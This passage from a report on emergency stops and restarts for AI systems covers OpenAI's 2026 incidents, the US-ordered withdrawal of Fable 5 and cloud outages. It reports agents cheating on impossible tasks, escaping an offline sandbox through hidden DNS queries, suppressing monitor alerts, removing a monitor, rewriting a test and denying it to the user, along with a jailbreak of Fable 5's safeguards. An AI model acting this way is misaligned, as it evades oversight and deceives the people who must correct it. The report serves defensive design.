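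Time to safety, counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, included eleven and a half days for detection, five and a half hours from the alert to the first stops, and about ten more days to find and end the remaining copies. Acting on the June alert, or having a complete inventory, would have saved far more time than a faster command for ending jobs.

These containment dates come from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings in its investigation. METR and Redwood Research did not examine OpenAI's response, which was outside the agreed scope of their work. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the main research model, but they have not confirmed that no other copies exist.

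### When a government orders the stop

A month earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, although the company considered the withdrawal unnecessary. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and given selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon told government officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called.

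An official told Axios that the administration spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Fortune (2026) reported the same deadline, but its source was also familiar with Anthropic, so the two reports may not be independent.

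Neither model was offline by 2:30 p.m. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., nine hours after the telephone call and less than five after the written order. A company that expects such calls should decide in advance whether it will act on a spoken demand or wait for a legal document, and who will make that decision.

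The order barred access only by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. To keep serving approved customers in an emergency, a developer has to know who they are beforehand.

Customers lost access abruptly. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Simon Willison's program made a last successful call to the model, then began receiving a "not found" error. Vercel, which resells access to models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer with a tested fallback could have switched to one of them.

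Businesses that had embedded Fable 5 in their own software would also need to find every system connected to it. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that the restrictions could cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes data to the model.

The Fable 5 case gives little evidence of how quickly Anthropic could stop misbehaving agents. The order concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic could comply by refusing requests, without searching for leftover scripts or for copies that agents had started themselves.

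The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided it by taking the Amazon report seriously and pausing access voluntarily. Anthropic replied that a narrow way around one safeguard should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was disproportionate. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific technical reasons, so the government's case is hard to assess.

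Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days after the cut-off, and was due to return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services later.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards).

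A government can ask a company to restrict access to a model instead of withdrawing it. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Approving a restart

The export controls determined who had to approve Fable 5's return. When a company stops its own work, it may be less clear who must approve a restart. OpenAI said in its August report that it still had to clarify responsibility for certain decisions, including approval of restoration. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders that makes recommendations to the company's leadership, reviewed the repairs. A board committee oversees safety, but neither body's role establishes who can refuse a restart at short notice.

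Before an incident, a developer should name the person who will decide whether to restart. That person's deadlines should not depend on the stopped work, because the pressure to resume can be considerable. OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The incident commander can certify that the old activity has stopped, but deciding whether the repaired system is safe to run is a separate judgment that needs different evidence.

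The failed restart of 7 July suggests that the evidence given to the approver should explain the agents' behaviour as well as list the repaired flaws. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. When agents couldn't solve a task by legitimate means, they looked for ways to cheat. A restart trial that used only solvable tasks would have left out the conditions that produced most of the trouble.

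A few short trial runs could look safe even if the full evaluation was still dangerous. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and the attack also depended on many agents running at once and sharing what they found. A better trial would include impossible tasks, long runs and several agents, in an environment isolated from anything they could damage. Engineers should also test the stop command during the trial, when a failure would do little harm.

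Testing the same behaviour before and after a repair gives the approver clearer evidence of whether the repair worked. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and controlling software that OpenAI uses in its public products. This is encouraging for those products, but it doesn't show whether evaluations like ExploitGym are safe, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym without those protections to measure the model's full abilities.

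Before restarting a training run, engineers also have to decide which checkpoint to resume from. In reinforcement learning, software rewards a model for completing tasks, so a model that cheats successfully can learn to cheat more often. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to break out of the assigned environment had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. If no checkpoint remains from before such behavior developed, engineers have to train it out of the model or abandon the model.

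OpenAI abandoned this training run. It says it is setting severity thresholds for later runs to determine whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or leave it until the next run.

### Restarting in stages

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code, then reviewed each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first. Low-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically when OpenAI cleared other work.

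Reviewing workloads one by one is slow, but each approval covers a defined activity. If a company has 40 stopped workloads and can review four a day, the last one waits ten working days, so choosing the review order is a safety decision. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure environments. That order makes sense if the results will help the company judge the riskier projects.

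OpenAI faced a new risk before it had finished recovering from the old one. On 7 August it said that tests of Astra, its next major model, could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that, as of OpenAI's August update, the company's strongest protections were mandatory only for Astra and for cyber-model workloads.

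OpenAI paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It used the smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour while it held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large run it had put on hold on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

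This restart was much more careful than the one on 7 July, when agents were back on the internet within hours. Small runs can show whether the new isolation works and whether training still rewards cheating. They are weaker evidence about behaviour that appears only after long training or among many agents, so whoever approves a larger run should set limits at which the run will be stopped. OpenAI had to stop again in September, when a research model reached the internet.

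## Choosing between human decisions, timers and automatic triggers

On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping a dangerous evaluation. Software could have ended its jobs within seconds. But most alerts about rare dangers are false, so automatically stopping work at every alert would also interrupt a lot of harmless research. A developer has to decide in advance how much of each decision to leave to people.

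### Four designs

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) ranks automation on a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Levels 5 to 7 matter most for emergency stops. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the person. The table applies the scale to four ways of stopping an AI system.

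| Design | Level | What it needs | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | 1 to 4 | A responder who is awake, understands the evidence and has permission to act | Slow or unfamiliar problems |
| The system proposes and a person approves | 5 | A prepared command with a clear scope, and a responder who answers quickly | Rolling back a public model, where a needless change would disrupt many customers |
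| Timed default stop | 6 | A timer that only a decision can cancel, and a stop command that works without staff | Serious alerts about internal evaluations and training runs |
| Fully automatic stop | 7 | A precise trigger and a cheap or easily reversed stop | Single sessions, clear breaches of a boundary, and harm that outpaces people |

The designs differ most when nobody answers the alert. The activity continues under the first two but ends under a timed default or a fully automatic stop. Levels above 7, at which the computer may not tell anyone what it did, are a poor choice here because after a stop, staff still have to revoke credentials and look for anything the agents left behind.

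Parasuraman and colleagues apply their scale separately to four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A developer can therefore automate detection almost completely and still stop everything by hand, or automate the stop and leave the next step to a person. For agents that work on long tasks, OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user to examine it, so a false alarm interrupts only one user's work.

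### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a new rule for serious alerts on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets two limits of half an hour each:

- **Notification.** The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
- **Response.** If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

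The first limit is a goal, measured from when the monitor flags the activity, which may be some time after an agent begins it. If staff use both limits in full, the decision to pause comes an hour after the monitor flags the activity. Stopping the jobs and checking that they have stopped takes more time.

The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, so the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue after the June alert would have had to show that the alert was false. A developer that copies the rule should define "false", because a responder might use the word for an alert about real activity that looked harmless.

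OpenAI's own wording leaves staff to pause the work manually, although CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues "will automatically pause the work". The rule requires a pause by default once the time limit passes, but if the paged teams do nothing, the activity continues.

In August the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it also covered all other use of Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

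A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it doesn't always reflect the model's real motives, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions.

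OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also explains that, when staff reviewed old training runs and evaluations, they used hindsight to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor improved in this way should do well on the July records but may do worse on an unfamiliar attack. Paging staff also doesn't stop an attack by itself. The June alert reached staff two weeks before the breach but didn't prevent it.

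### What was still being built

By late August OpenAI had the alerts, round-the-clock paging for the most severe ones, and the expectation that staff would pause the activity. Paged responders could also choose to end the experiments concerned. Three further measures were unfinished:

- **Termination when nobody answers.** OpenAI was working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if paged staff did not respond within "a short period of time". It gave no figure.
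- **Company-wide halting tools.** These would let responders stop evaluations by type.
- **Automatic shutdown.** The company's stated end goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also reports.

On 2 September, OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web (2026). Less than three weeks later, an incident involving an agent gave the company a reason to use such a capability.

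### The stop of 20 September

OpenAI was training a model on a search task that it was supposed to do offline. An agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network blocked the request. The agent then found that the environment still answered some queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. It hid a question in a DNS query and got a reply from the chatbot.

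DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish account of OpenAI's incident report, gives the clock times without a time zone. The row for 10:32 is calculated from the August rule.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives its first answer from outside |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises an alert at the highest priority, called P0 |
| 10:05 | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes for showing that the alert is false run out |
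| 12:34 | Staff stop the training run by hand |

The monitor easily met the notification goal. The stop came two hours and 32 minutes after the alert, about two hours later than the rule called for. The agent had 164 minutes between the first outside answer and the stop. It would have had 42 minutes if staff had paused the run at the 30-minute limit.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. The company had therefore apparently added some form of automatic stop since its August report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failure, but both accounts rely on OpenAI's incident report, so they don't confirm each other. Neither explains why the automatic stop failed or why staff then took so long to stop the run. The responder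 may have assumed that the software had already stopped it.

The direct harm seems to have been small. After a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions, 14 of them containing clues from its task. The other four were about ways to search the web, fetch websites or find services that could carry more traffic through DNS. The agent never identified the author, and said so in its final answer. A more capable outside service might have given it much wider access during those two and a half hours.

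Detection was less reliable than the 12-minute alert suggests. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor had not given all of these cases the expected severity rating. In some, it treated the agent's failure to get useful information as a sign that the agent had not reached the internet. A separate sensor for unusual DNS traffic did not cover this training environment.

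NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes OpenAI on the safety case, the written argument that the run was safe enough to proceed. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the attempt on 20 September, but detecting it didn't stop it.

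The termination tool that OpenAI described in August might not have helped, because it was meant for alerts that nobody answers, and someone answered this one within three minutes. If acknowledging an alert cancels the timer, the timer protects against a responder who is asleep but not one who is slow or unsure. The timer should keep running until a named person records that the alert is false.

A faster response is possible. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, discovered that an OpenAI model had used real outside accounts and services during one of the institute's cyber evaluations. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The comparison is loose because the circumstances differed, but the institute had to isolate several machines,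 while OpenAI had to end one training run.

Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its August measures. One incident can't establish how often the rule works, but it shows that a serious alert can reach a person quickly and the pause can still come late. OpenAI abandoned training of that model and began revising its response procedures and testing the chain from alert to response.

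### Alerts that reach nobody

A timer starts only when an alert arrives, so it may never start if monitoring has been weakened. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026, in which the company's coding agents had weakened the monitoring.

In the first, a researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to write test tasks from comments in Slack, a workplace messaging service, and told it not to post anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent eventually decided to suppress the monitor's alerts as well. A second agent working for it emptied their recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person saw them.

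In the second case, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitor while moving some serving code. It also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

OpenAI did not rate either case P0, the only level that immediately pages its security team, and nothing stopped either run automatically. The company has also seen several cases where an agent launched new work with monitoring switched off. OpenAI was still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026).

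These cases need a trigger that acts when monitoring is missing. OpenAI intends to demand a safety case for the monitoring of each type of workload, and to have software end any workload that lacks one. Software can apply this rule without waiting for a person, because applying it doesn't require judging what an agent intends. But checking that the monitor is running would have missed the first case, where the monitor was still recording. A better check sends a test alert at intervals and stops the work if no responder receives it.

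Monitors also stall for ordinary reasons, as in the first case, so an automatic stop for missing monitoring will interrupt harmless work. A developer can limit the disruption by pausing the job in a resumable state.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is dangerous. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

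real alerts = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

chance that an alert is real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 alerts are false, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. Catching every dangerous session would raise the chance that an alert is real only slightly, to about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%.

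A 90% catch rate may also be too optimistic. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of them all ten times, and caught only eight every time. These attacks were probably harder to spot than an agent's ordinary misbehaviour. Still, at a 50% catch rate, the developer in the example would miss a dangerous session every two days on average, instead of one every ten.

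The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the type of work. If one session in 1,000 were dangerous, 47% of the same monitor's alerts would be real. Some workloads, such as OpenAI's cyber evaluations in July, are riskier than that. An alert from such an evaluation justifies a much quicker stop than the same alert from an agent that formats spreadsheets.

### When a stop is worth its cost

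Let C be the cost of a needless stop, L the loss that stopping a real incident would prevent, and p the chance that the alert is real. Stopping costs (1 − p) × C on average, because the money is wasted only if the alert is false. Carrying on costs p × L. Stopping is therefore worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

In the example, p is 0.89%. If a needless stop costs $50,000, the decision depends on the size of the loss:

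| Loss prevented (L) | Break-even chance | False alarms cost per day | Stops save per day | Stop at every alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.50% | $5 million | $9 million | Yes |
| $5 million | 0.99% | $5 million | $4.5 million | No |

The answer changes when L is about $5.6 million, and few developers could estimate a future loss that precisely. Even past losses are uncertain. Forlini reports that experts estimate the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation of the July attack at $4 million to $15 million. That range includes the break-even point, and it leaves out Hugging Face's losses and the cost of delayed research.

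A developer can make the decision depend less on such guesses by stopping less at a time. If ending one session wastes only $50 of work and would prevent a $5 million loss in a real incident, it is worthwhile even when the chance of an incident is one in 100,000. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that, according to Axios, an operator can use to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. However, stopping only one session may prevent very little. In July, agents shared stolen credentials, so ending one of them would have left the others able to continue.

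A second check also helps. Suppose another monitor reviews every alert, dismisses 90% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. About ten false alarms a day remain, and the chance that an alert is real rises to 7.5%. Stopping is then worthwhile for any loss above about $620,000. However, the system misses one more dangerous session roughly every 11 days. OpenAI's monitoring works similarly, with detectors that take little compute passing cases to more thorough investigators.

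Operators can use the same arithmetic to decide when to wait for a person. Suppose a reviewer can always settle an alert correctly in 30 minutes. Waiting then risks only the harm a real incident would do in that time, which replaces L in the formula. With the original monitor, an immediate stop is cheaper only if that harm would exceed about $5.6 million. If the harm would be less, a timed default is the better choice.

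Reviewing a hundred alerts a day at 30 minutes each takes 50 hours of staff time, or more than six people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. A smaller team will rush or let the timers run out, so many false alarms will end in needless stops. Frequent alarms also cause alert fatigue, in which reviewers take them less seriously.

Some triggers are precise enough to act on without human review. If an agent in a training environment that is supposed to be offline receives a reply from an outside server, the environment's isolation has failed, whatever the agent was trying to do. Software can reasonably stop that run at once and let people investigate afterwards. Ambiguous signs, such as a suspicious sentence in an agent's reasoning, suit a timer better.

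### Who may stop, and who may overrule

The arithmetic is of little use to a responder who needs permission to act. OpenAI's August report gives paged responders the option to end the experiments concerned. But according to the same report, the company still had to clarify who has authority to pause or terminate activity, isolate systems and notify outsiders. A responder who read both passages during an incident might reasonably hesitate.

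For internal work, the responder on duty should be able to stop any evaluation, training run or group of agents without asking permission. A mistaken pause mostly wastes money and time. Management should accept those losses in writing beforehand, because a responder who has to defend every $50,000 mistake will soon start waiting for more evidence. Withdrawing a public model can harm customers, so the incident commander should normally make that decision. If neither the commander nor a deputy answers within a few minutes, the responder should decide.

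Clearing an alert should be harder than stopping the work. OpenAI pages three teams, but its rule doesn't specify whether one team alone can declare an alert false. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a real alert, and their errors are independent. The chance of a wrong dismissal is about 27% (1 − 0.9³) if any one team can clear the alert, but 0.1% (0.1³) if all three have to agree. Real teams see the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller. Requiring agreement also causes more needless pauses.

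It is safest to stop the work first and settle disagreements afterward. The head of a research project may know that an alert has an innocent explanation and should be able to present the evidence, but shouldn't be able to cancel the timer, because they have deadlines to meet. Once the work has stopped, the incident commander can overrule the responder and should record the reason and the time.

Agents should have no authority over monitors, alerts or timers. In the October case involving Astra, another agent told Astra never to disable the monitor. Astra then passed the job to a second agent with looser wording, and Astra and that agent both treated the monitor as optional. OpenAI has since updated Auto-Review, the automated reviewer it requires for internal use of its Codex coding agents, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. A stronger arrangement would also keep the monitor's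 settings, the list of alert recipients and the timer in a system that agents can't edit.

Governments may also claim the right to order a stop. According to Stan, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the US secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave that decision to the companies. Since 2 August, the European Commission has had a narrower power to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, The Next Web reports. A developer should decide who receives such an order and who can carry it out at night, since the responder on duty may be the first to hear of it.

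## How automated stops and rollbacks fail

A stop command may fail even when the responder has clear authority to stop the AI system. AI developers have published few accounts of such failures, so most of the detailed evidence comes from cloud companies and one brokerage firm. Companies tend to write these accounts after serious failures rather than successful stops, so the cases show how emergency controls fail but not how often they do.

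Carrying out a decision is usually the fastest part of a response, but it can become the slowest. In the table's three outages, engineers found the cause long before they finished the repair. The times come from OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, and Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

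| Outage | Cause found | First recovery | End of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11 December 2024 | As users began to notice, 3 minutes after the first alert | 1 h 20 min | 4 h 22 min |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Within 10 min | About 40 min | Up to about 2 h 40 min in one large region |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), 19–20 October 2025 | 50 min | 1 h 27 min, for some internal services | 14 h 32 min |

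### A stop that needs the failed system

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters of machines, which it manages with Kubernetes software. Each cluster has a data plane, which runs the models, and its own control plane. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new service to collect measurements from the control planes. The service's settings made every machine send requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster.

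The total load therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of machines. Suppose a test cluster has 100 machines and a live one has 5,000. The live cluster has 50 times as many machines, and each machine's requests take 50 times as much work to process, so its control plane has 2,500 times the work. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem.

In most of the large clusters, the control plane became overloaded. Alerts reached engineers at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and by 3:16 they knew the cause. To fix it they had to remove the new service, but they needed the control plane to do that. To regain access, they tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new requests to the control plane, and giving it more servers, all at the same time. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38.

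Responders trying to shut down agents in those clusters could have faced the same obstacle. The data plane can run largely without the control plane, at least until its programs can no longer find one another's addresses, so agents might have kept working while nobody could end their jobs. OpenAI said it would build emergency access to the control plane that works in any circumstances, and would deliberately release bad changes to check that its systems roll them back.

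A developer can also use leases to stop machines that commands can't reach. Each machine gets permission to run the model for, say, five minutes and has to keep renewing it. If responders stop granting renewals, every copy stops within five minutes. But a control-plane outage would also stop healthy models, so leases suit risky evaluations better than public services.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers lost both their normal and backup routes into the company's data centres. According to Facebook (2021), someone ran a routine maintenance command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links the data centres, and it disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The company gave Communications of the ACM no further details about the tool when asked, so outsiders can't judge whether better testing would have found the bug.

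An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, because this usually means their own connection is faulty. This time they all lost contact at once and withdrew. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the tools engineers use to investigate outages. Facebook had to send staff to the data centres, where physical security delayed them and the equipment was hard to modify even on site.

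An emergency route should therefore have its own network, login system and list of addresses. Engineers should test it with the ordinary route switched off, because otherwise the test may not reveal what the two routes share.

Login problems can lock staff out even when the network works. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. Its *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both outages. Some customers were locked out too, because the dashboard's login page relied on a bot check that had failed. The company planned to revise its "break-glass" procedures, which let certain staff give themselves extra permissions in an emergency. An AI developer also has to keep such credentials out of agents' reach, since OpenAI's agents read many stored secrets in July 2026.

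### Automation that causes the fault

AWS runs DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on. Two programs keep the database's DNS records up to date. The Planner writes plans that list which servers should receive traffic, and three copies of the Enactor apply them. The copies work independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails.

On 19 October 2025, two of the copies interfered with each other:

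1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted old plans, including the one that was now in use.

The record for the database's main regional address was now empty, so nothing could make a new connection through it. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct it by hand. Afterwards, AWS switched off this automation worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans.

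The three copies guarded against the loss of one but made this conflict possible. The first Enactor should have repeated its check at the moment it wrote the record, and the clean-up should have skipped any plan in use. Software that deletes old versions of an AI model could similarly delete one that a rollback has just put back into service. A release tool might also keep moving users to the new model while a rollback tool moves them back. An emergency rollback should therefore begin by freezing releases and clean-up jobs.

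### A rollback that makes matters worse

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the incident in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers since 27 July, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to orders, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. The flag now activated a new function on the seven updated servers, but on the eighth it still activated Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg could no longer stop when an order was complete, because in 2005 the firm had moved the counter that tracked this and had not tested the function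 again.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg as well. The SEC order doesn't give the time of the rollback within the 45 minutes, so the share of the loss it caused is unknown.

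Knight restored the old code without changing the orders that activated it. A developer that restores old weights under new settings risks the same mismatch. Engineers should check which version each machine is running and try the reversal on one machine first. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, however, so it needed to disconnect the servers before doing either. The SEC found that Knight's technicians lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group's software automatically stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

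### Missed warnings

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of unexplained trades building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

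Its main risk monitor was also poorly suited to an emergency. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its reports became inaccurate.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have exposed the fault quickly, and the SEC criticised Knight for having no control that did this. A developer can similarly compare the number of agents running with the number that staff approved. If 1,000 are running and staff approved 200, software can block new launches before anyone works out what the other 800 are doing.

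Warnings can also come too late. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, machines could keep using stored copies of one another's addresses for up to about 20 minutes after the control plane failed. According to the company's timeline, the change reached all clusters over 29 minutes, from 2:51 to 3:20 p.m. About two-thirds of that time could pass before the stored addresses in the first cluster expired. Each stage of a staged release has to last longer than a fault can stay hidden, or the release will spread the fault before anyone sees it.

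An outage can also disable the systems that should report it. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first notice of an outage because the outage had disabled its public status service. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. The software that checks whether monitoring has stopped should therefore run on separate infrastructure.

### Stopping healthy systems

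False alarms outnumber real ones when dangerous events are rare, and an automatic stop can turn each false alarm into an outage. During the October 2025 incident, AWS was adding new servers before their network connections were fully ready. When some of these servers failed automatic health checks, the system took them out of service, then put them back when they passed the next check. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which then began moving traffic away from whole locations, removing servers that were working.

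Monitors detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and at 9:36 engineers disabled the automatic removals, which resolved the connection errors. AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit would also have helped Facebook, where all the DNS servers applied the same sensible rule at once. If every sensor reports a failure in the same minute, the fault may well be in something they share.

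If a limit on automatic removals prevents software from ever stopping more than a tenth of the machines, the software can't shut down a dangerous model. AI developers therefore need to keep the limit for routine health checks and have a separate emergency stop that is exempt from it. Only a few people or triggers should be able to activate the emergency stop.

Developers also have to decide what happens when a safety check breaks. A check "fails open" if traffic passes without it, and "fails closed" if traffic stops. After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both planned to make more of their systems fail open, which is reasonable for a check on customers' usage limits. But if a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen fails open, users can get those instructions. That filter should fail closed, even though a bug in it will then interrupt ordinary conversations.

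### Restarts that overload the service

Google's June 2025 outage began with a new check on customers' usage limits. Google had added the check on 29 May, along with an emergency switch for turning it off. The faulty part didn't run until 12 June, when someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the software that approves customers' requests crashed everywhere.

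Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The emergency switch already existed, but it was ready to deploy only after about 25 minutes and was in place everywhere within 40. Even in a response that was quick for a company of Google's size, a prepared stop can take half an hour after engineers know what is wrong.

In the larger regions, the restart then overloaded a database, because many copies of the crashed software started at the same time and all read from it. The software had no randomised exponential backoff, which makes each program wait longer after every failed attempt and randomly varies the waits so that the programs don't all retry together. Engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some of the reads to other databases. Full recovery took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes in one large region.

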